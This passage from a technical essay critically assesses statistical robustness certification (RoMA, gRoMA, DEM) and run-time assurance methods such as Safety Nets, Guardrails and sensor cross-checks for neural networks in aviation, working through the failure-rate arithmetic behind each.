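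In Levy and Katz's example, the scores averaged 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so roughly 4% of copies should score above it. RoMA therefore gives the picture a robustness score of about 96%.

That score depends heavily on the threshold. The confidence scores for all labels add up to 1, so the network is always wrong when an incorrect label scores above 0.5. The fitted curve has an average of 0.499, which implies that the network mislabelled about half of the copies. RoMA did not count most of these errors because the network was less than 60% confident in them. Levy and Katz argue that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when confidence is so low. That is a reasonable design, but the score then describes the network and the warning system together, and someone has to show that the warning works.

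On a network for CIFAR-10 pictures, fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test pictures had normally distributed scores before the transformation. With it, RoMA produced a result for about 90% of the pictures at this level of change. The average chance of a confident error ranged from 0.6% for trucks to 2.9% for cats. Such differences are useful to know because, as Levy and Katz suggest, a buyer of a traffic-sign reader might demand more stability for stop signs than for parking signs.

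### gRoMA averages over a category

A result for one picture is weak evidence about a whole network, so *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extended RoMA to whole categories. It samples pictures from a category, discards those the network already mislabels, runs RoMA on each of the rest and averages the results. With 100 pictures per category and a different CIFAR-10 network, the averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. All the aeroplane pictures showed the Airbus A320.

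A sample average can differ from the true average, and gRoMA limits this risk with Hoeffding's inequality. If $n$ independent values all lie within a range of width $R$, the chance that their average is off by $t$ or more is at most

$$2\,e^{-2nt^2/R^2}.$$

Levy and colleagues allowed an error of five percentage points ($t=0.05$) and calculated that the chance of a larger error was below 0.16% in every category. Five points is large compared with these results. If a score of 99.52% could be five points too high, it only supports a robustness of at least 94.52%, which means a failure rate of up to about one in 18.

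Even this small claim depends on an assumption about $R$. A robustness score can be anything from 0 to 1, which makes $R=1$. With 100 pictures, the formula then gives an upper limit of 1.2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The researchers instead set the range to five standard deviations on either side of the average, which is much narrower. This would be justified if the scores followed a bell curve, but flips tend to cluster on a few pictures, and such a range leaves out rare pictures with very low scores.

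### A failure limit set by an authority

In April 2026, Levy and Perl proposed a two-stage regulatory certificate based on these tools. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of perturbations that the system must withstand. The developer then uses RoMA and gRoMA to calculate an upper limit on the system's failure rate, and the system passes if this limit is no higher than the authority's figure. After an update, the developer repeats the test.

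They illustrate the idea with a camera network for emergency braking and a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour, borrowed from aviation. The authority divides the limit among conditions such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise:

$$\sum_i w_i\,P(\text{failure in condition } i)\le 10^{-9},$$

where $w_i$ is the share of time that the car spends in condition $i$. For example, if glare is present 1% of the time and gets half of the budget, the system may fail in glare with a probability of up to $5\times10^{-8}$. Levy and Perl report no measurements for this system, so the example explains the procedure but does not show that any network would pass.

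The first stage has advantages. The acceptable level of risk is a political decision, which developers now often make without saying so when they choose a test and a pass mark. If the limit were published, other people could object to it, and a second laboratory could repeat the test against the same figure. EASA lets the applicant set acceptable levels of stability, so a figure from an authority would fill a gap there too.

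The second stage is much weaker. RoMA estimates a probability per perturbed picture, while the limit in the example is per hour. At ten pictures a second, one failure in a billion hours is about one in $3.6\times10^{13}$ pictures, if failures are independent and each one matters. Levy and Perl compare the two figures without making this conversion.

They also write that Hoeffding's inequality allows a developer to calculate the necessary sample size in advance. It does, but the answer is discouraging. To limit an error to $10^{-9}$ with 99% confidence, the one-sided version of the formula requires

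$$n=\frac{\ln 100}{2\times(10^{-9})^2}\approx2.3\times10^{18}$$

samples, or about 73,000 years at a million samples a second. Simply counting failures would be far cheaper. By the same reasoning as the $3/n$ bound, 4.6 billion samples without a failure support the same limit at 99% confidence. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative, but they do not mention how large these numbers are.

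When the scores do not fit a bell curve, Levy and Perl suggest redefining the range of perturbations until the scores fit, and marking the rest of the range as uncertified. For a language model, this could mean testing synonyms instead of typing errors. But the authority chose the original range because users or cameras produce those perturbations. If the developer can swap them for ones with more convenient statistics, the certificate no longer covers the perturbations the authority chose.

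### The comparison with exact counts

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) provides the main evidence for RoMA's accuracy. It compares RoMA with Exact Count, which divides the input range into smaller and smaller regions until each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the unsafe ones. The table converts the paper's robustness scores into failure rates.

| Network | Exact failure rate | RoMA's estimate |
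|---|---|---|
| Model_5_09 | 10.60% | 9.64% |
| Model_2_20 | 20.88% | 20.76% |
| Model_5_50 | 50.33% | 50.48% |
| Model_2_56 | 55.44% | 54.44% |
| Model_2_68 | 68.20% | 67.94% |
| Model_5_95 | 95.35% | 95.41% |
| Five ACAS Xu networks | no result within 24 hours | 0.8% to 2.8% |

All the agreement between RoMA and Exact Count comes from six artificial networks. Exact Count did not finish on any of the five ACAS Xu networks, so nobody knows how accurate RoMA's estimates for them are. Levy and Perl nevertheless summarise the results as agreement to within 1% on small networks "such as the 300-neuron ACAS Xu models". RoMA took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each ACAS Xu estimate, which shows that it is fast.

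The six networks with exact results fail on between a tenth and nearly all of their inputs. At such rates, a tester could run 10,000 random inputs and count the failures, without fitting a bell curve, and the estimate would have a standard error of at most half a percentage point. The comparison therefore shows that RoMA works about as well as counting when failures are common. It does not test RoMA's advantage over counting, which is the ability to estimate failures too rare to appear in the sample.

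A second check has the same weakness. Levy, Ashrov and Katz tried every possible one-letter typing error in a set of film-review sentences. A language model still gave the right answer for 94.61% of the altered sentences, and RoMA had estimated 94.44% from a smaller sample. The estimate was accurate even though the scores had failed the test for a normal distribution, so its accuracy can't be evidence that scores are normally distributed.

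### From one in a hundred to one in a billion

A difference of one percentage point is ten million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion. To claim such a rate from 1,000 samples, a tester has to extend the fitted curve far beyond the data. The highest of 1,000 values from a normal distribution typically lies a little more than three standard deviations above the average. A one-in-a-billion value lies six standard deviations above the average, and the sample typically contains no values between the two.

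Suppose first that the scores are normal and that the threshold is exactly six standard deviations above the average. The tester has to estimate the average and the standard deviation from 1,000 samples, and this far from the average, small errors in either one greatly change the estimated failure rate. In 95% of tests, that estimate would fall between about 0.2 and 5 in a billion. An estimate that can be five times too low or too high might be acceptable if there were no other source of error.

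The larger risk is that the scores are not normally distributed. A network's wrong-label scores might follow the same curve for nearly all copies of a picture but jump to a confident wrong answer on one copy in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 copies would have a 99% chance of missing every such jump. RoMA would then estimate a failure rate of around one in a billion, when the true rate is 10,000 times higher. Such jumps are what brittleness means, so they are a natural concern here.

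Levy and Katz write that their test for a normal distribution guarantees sound results. But a test on 1,000 samples can only detect departures from normality that show up in those samples, and the one in this example usually would not. The scores also cannot be exactly normal, because they are limited to values between 0 and 1, while a normal distribution has no limits. The fitted curve could therefore also overstate the failure rate, for instance if no perturbation in the allowed range causes an error. A tester cannot tell from the sample alone whether the curve overstates or understates the rate.

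Averaging over a category adds a similar problem. If one picture in 1,000 has a failure rate of one in 1,000, the average rate for the category is at least one in a million, however stable the other pictures are. A sample of 100 pictures would include no such picture about 90% of the time.

Some of these objections don't apply when the limits are less strict. RoMA can help a developer compare two versions of a network or find its weakest category, as long as someone checks the results by counting failures. A proof can also support a sampled estimate. If a verifier shows that no brightness change alters a picture's label, the failure rate for that picture and that kind of change is zero, apart from rounding, and no curve is needed to estimate it.

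An authority could adopt Levy and Perl's first stage and replace RoMA with a plain count of failures under the stated conditions. This would work for modest limits. For a limit of one in a billion, the developer would still need evidence about the rare cases from a source other than a fitted curve.

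## Limiting the harm a brittle network can do

No test, sampling method or proof can yet show that a camera network fails only once in a billion hours. Developers can instead accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and design the rest of the aircraft to correct its errors, block them or make them harmless.

### Storing the network's mistakes

Correction works best when a network only has to imitate a table. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which replace a large lookup table, are of this kind. The table contains the right advice for every situation it lists, so a developer can find every mistake the network makes in those situations. A Safety Net stores the corrections in a second, smaller table:

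1. Train the network on the whole reference table.
2. Run it at every grid point, meaning every combination of distance, angle and other values in the table.
3. Wherever the network is wrong, save the correct advice.
4. In flight, round the measured situation to the nearest grid point and look there first. Use the network only if the table of corrections has no entry for that point.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built Safety Nets for two simplified open-source systems. One, HCAS, advises pilots to turn, and the other, VCAS, advises them to climb or descend.

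| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Grid points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the table of corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Total size | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |

A more accurate network needs fewer corrections, but a larger network itself takes up more memory. The best designs had three to five hidden layers with 50 to 100 neurons each. Wider layers hardly reduced the typical number of mistakes and made it vary more between training runs. A training run that produces more mistakes makes the table of corrections longer, but the advice at the grid points stays correct.

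Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB that a table for the real ACAS X would need. The comparison is too favourable, because HCAS and VCAS cover far fewer situations. A plain table with one byte of advice per grid point would give the same advice and take 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, in each case less than the Safety Net, though a more compact format could shrink the VCAS Safety Net to an estimated 20 MiB. The study therefore shows that the corrections work, but not that they save much memory at this scale. Compression would matter much more for a full version of ACAS Xu, which could have about 1.2 billion grid points per network instead of 53,792.

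### Between the grid points

The network is guaranteed to give correct advice only at the grid points. In flight, the system rounds every situation to one of these points before passing it to the network, so brittleness between the points can do no harm.

But the rounding also causes errors. HCAS has a grid point every nine degrees of bearing, so it can treat an aircraft 40,000 feet away as if it were about 3,100 feet to one side of its true position. A tiny change in the measured bearing can also change which grid point is used, and with it the advice. The original system reduces these jumps by interpolating, or blending the values of neighbouring points. A Safety Net can therefore give different advice from the original system between grid points, and the study did not test whether that advice is safe.

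An earlier version, from 2021, did cover the space between grid points. Its developers divided the possible situations into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification to check the network's advice throughout each box. If the check failed, they stored the table's advice for the whole box. But they did this only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach, and their networks took up at least 122 MB.

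Christensen and colleagues argue that checking every grid point meets several of EASA's objectives, including the one on stability across the ODD. That seems too generous, because real encounters can fall anywhere between the points. An applicant would still have to show that each point's advice is safe for all the situations the system rounds to it. The applicant should also repeat the check on the flight computer, whose arithmetic may round differently. Running all the VCAS grid points would take about half an hour on the researchers' workstation.

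This method cannot work for a camera. Even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible versions, and nobody has a table of the right answers.

### A monitor that can take over

Another approach stops the aircraft from acting on the network's dangerous mistakes, without correcting the network itself. ASTM International, a standards organisation, describes it for unmanned aircraft in its standard F3269. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains that a monitor built from conventional, verified software watches a complex function, such as a neural network, and switches to a safe backup if the function behaves dangerously. The hope is that the FAA will accept the monitor as sufficient protection, so that developers can later retrain or otherwise change the network without recertifying the aircraft.

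This approach is generally called run-time assurance, and *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls it the most likely near-term path to certifying advanced control systems. One existing example, Auto GCAS, contains no neural network. It pulls up an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, but only after a human pilot would have acted, so that it rarely interferes with normal flying. NASA has also flight-tested the approach on drones, using safety software that runs independently of the drone's unassured autopilot (Ancel, 2024).

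In September 2024, a test pilot deliberately tried to push a modified F-16 fighter past its safety limits while a monitor called Guardrails held it back. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe how it works. Guardrails repeatedly calculates what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level 180-degree turn. It finds the smallest margin $h$ to any limit along that path and blends the two sets of commands:

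$$\text{command}=(1-\lambda)\times\text{pilot}+\lambda\times\text{backup},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,h)} .$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how early the monitor intervenes. If $\beta$ were 0.01 per foot, for example, the backup's share $\lambda$ would be 0.7% at a margin of 500 feet, 37% at 100 feet and 100% at zero.

The aircraft stayed between its 18,700-foot floor and 22,700-foot ceiling and inside its permitted airspace. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the force on the aircraft exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g, because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than they do in the monitor's model. The aircraft also bobbed when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and Guardrails began to intervene fairly far from the floor.

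The monitor passed all 14 tests. Even if the tests had been a random sample, that result would support only a failure rate below about 19%, so most of the confidence in the monitor has to come from its mathematical guarantee, which applies to a model that treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. No neural network flew the aircraft in these tests. A pilot tried to break the limits instead, which is a demanding test, and Guardrails would handle a network's commands in the same way as the pilot's.

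### Checking a plan before flying it

Boeing has built a neural network that plans a path around another aircraft. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, report that it avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route in 98% of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. They consider the remaining 2% too many for the network to work alone, so they require a safety layer. The team demonstrated the system on a Cessna Caravan in 2021.

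The network's output is easy to check because the system turns it into a complete route of 20 points, spaced 20 seconds apart, before the aircraft starts to follow it. A monitor can predict where the other aircraft will be at each of those times, calculate the distance, and reject the route if the distance is too small. The check needs little more than Pythagoras's theorem, so engineers can review and test the code in the conventional way.

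*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a version with two planners, one neural and one conventional. The monitor predicts the outcome of both plans and selects one. Its developers also tried it with an intentionally defective network. Such protection is useful even for a network that does well in simulation. Engineers who analysed Boeing's network with the verifier Marabou found that the network does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

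A backup does not remove all of the 2%, though. In most of the failed simulations, the other aircraft started so close that a second planner probably could not have avoided a conflict either. The simulations also assumed perfect knowledge of the other aircraft's position and speed. If that information is wrong, the network and the monitor can make the same mistake.

### Why a camera network is harder to monitor

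Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network they protect. A monitor for collision avoidance can apply the simple rule of keeping the two aircraft far enough apart. For perception, engineers often can't define such a monitor, because it would have to decide whether the picture really shows a runway or a vehicle, which is the problem developers needed a neural network to solve.

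A monitor can limit the harm from a network's errors if another sensor measures the same thing. Collins Aerospace built a network that uses camera pictures to estimate a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline and steer it. Three conventional monitors estimated the same distance using GPS, inertial sensors and simple line detection. To provoke errors, the team trained the network only on morning pictures and ran it in the afternoon, and the monitors intervened.

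These monitors can be less precise than the network. A monitor with an error of five metres would be too imprecise for steering along a centreline, but it could still keep an aircraft on a runway 45 metres wide. But the monitors are not fully independent. The line detector's estimate can reset the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from the better of the other two estimates, so one wrongly detected line could cause errors in all three.

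The cross-check is possible because the aircraft carries a database of runway positions. No database lists a van that has just driven onto the runway, so if a network misses the van, GPS and inertial sensors can't reveal the mistake.

### Testing a single output

In *DEM*, Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024) propose a check that needs no second sensor. They assume that a network's answer is usually stable around an ordinary picture but unstable around an adversarial one. For each new picture, DEM makes 1,000 slightly altered random copies and counts how many get the same label as the original. If the count is above a threshold, the system accepts the label; otherwise it flags the label for a human expert. DEM sets the threshold and the size of the changes separately for each label.

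DEM was tested on CIFAR-10 images, using adversarial examples that differed from the originals by at most 0.005 per pixel value. The table shows some of the results for one of the two networks tested.

| Label | Ordinary pictures accepted | Adversarial pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Frog | 99% | 99% |
| Ship | 88% | 96% |
| Deer | 80% | 93% |
| Aeroplane | 63% | 92% |
| Cat | 51% | 91% |

Katz and colleagues concede that the overall results fall short of aerospace standards but consider the best categories good enough. The test was too small to support that. It included 452 adversarial pictures for the frog label, and even if DEM had caught them all, its miss rate could still be as high as about 0.7% by the $3/n$ rule.

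A more serious gap is that the results do not show whether DEM catches ordinary mistakes, because the researchers first removed every picture that this network mislabelled without an attack, about 12% of the test set. If a network gives the same wrong label to a picture and all its near copies, DEM will accept that label.

The false alarms would also be a heavy burden. If one picture in 10,000 were adversarial and DEM performed as it did on aeroplanes, it would correctly flag 92 pictures in a million and wrongly flag about 370,000. With a camera taking six frames a second, a pilot would have to judge about two flagged pictures every second. The system could discard flagged frames instead, but it would lose more than a third of its good frames.

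False alarms cause problems even when they are far rarer. If a landing system broke off the approach after any flagged frame, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame would interrupt about 59% of 900-frame approaches, assuming independent alarms. Christensen and colleagues note that TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system now in airliners, often gives false alerts that add to pilots' workload. Crews may also start to ignore an alarm that is usually false. Stopping a taxiing aircraft needlessly on a runway is also hazardous, so the Collins Aerospace system can slow the aircraft first, which gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates.

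### Averaging over frames

A system can also reduce errors by combining several outputs without deciding which one is wrong. Suppose a detector misses the runway in 1% of frames, and the landing system uses the majority result from three frames. If the misses are independent, the majority is wrong 0.03% of the time. Voting works well against flicker that lasts for one frame but does little against errors that last for many frames, as Daedalean's did.

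The same problem limits the averaging of measurements, such as the position of a runway edge. If the errors in any two of $n$ frames have a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error of the average, as a share of a single frame's error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\rho}\;.$$

Averaging a network's output over 20 frames reduces the standard deviation of its error to 22% of the single-frame value if the errors are independent, but only to 90% if the correlation between each pair of errors is $\rho=0.8$. Averaging over a longer period helps more, but it delays the system's response, and an aircraft flying at 40 metres a second covers 400 metres in ten seconds.

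### Two networks that fail together

Suppose an aircraft has two runway detectors, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours, and the landing system fails only if both do so in the same hour. The probability is

$$P(\text{both fail})=P(\text{first fails})\times P(\text{second fails, given that the first has}).$$

If the two detectors fail independently, the probability that both fail in a given hour is $10^{-5}\times10^{-5}=10^{-10}$, or one in 10 billion. If the second detector fails in 43% of the cases in which the first one does, the probability is $4.3\times10^{-6}$, or about once in 230,000 hours, so adding the second detector cuts the failure rate by little more than half.

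In the 2013 experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, enlarged perturbations made for one digit-recognition network also fooled a separately trained one 43% of the time. Haze and vibration are not designed to fool a network, so in flight a second network could share the first one's errors much less often.

But separately trained networks share many errors on ordinary pictures too. The CIFAR-10 networks that Summers and Dinneen trained with different seeds were each wrong on about 10% of pictures, and pairs of them disagreed on 10.7%. The two error rates add up to 20%. Pictures that only one network got wrong account for at most 10.7 points, because the networks disagree on every such picture. The other 9.3 points or more come from pictures that both got wrong, each counted twice, so both networks were wrong on at least 4.6% of pictures, nearly half of each network's errors. If their errors were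 independent, both would have been wrong on only 1%.

Butler and Finelli's objection to voting between program versions also applies to two detectors, because testing whether they fail independently takes as long as testing the whole system. To meet the limit of one failure in a billion hours, the second detector could fail at most once in every 10,000 times the first fails. Showing this would take 30,000 failures of the first detector, or three billion hours, with no joint failure.

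Developers therefore need reasons other than counts of joint failures to expect a network and its backup to fail independently. There is little reason to expect this of a second network trained on the same pictures and connected to the same camera. There is more reason to expect it of a satellite receiver, which low sun and haze do not affect, but developers still have to look for causes that could make both fail, such as a shared power supply or an error in the runway database.
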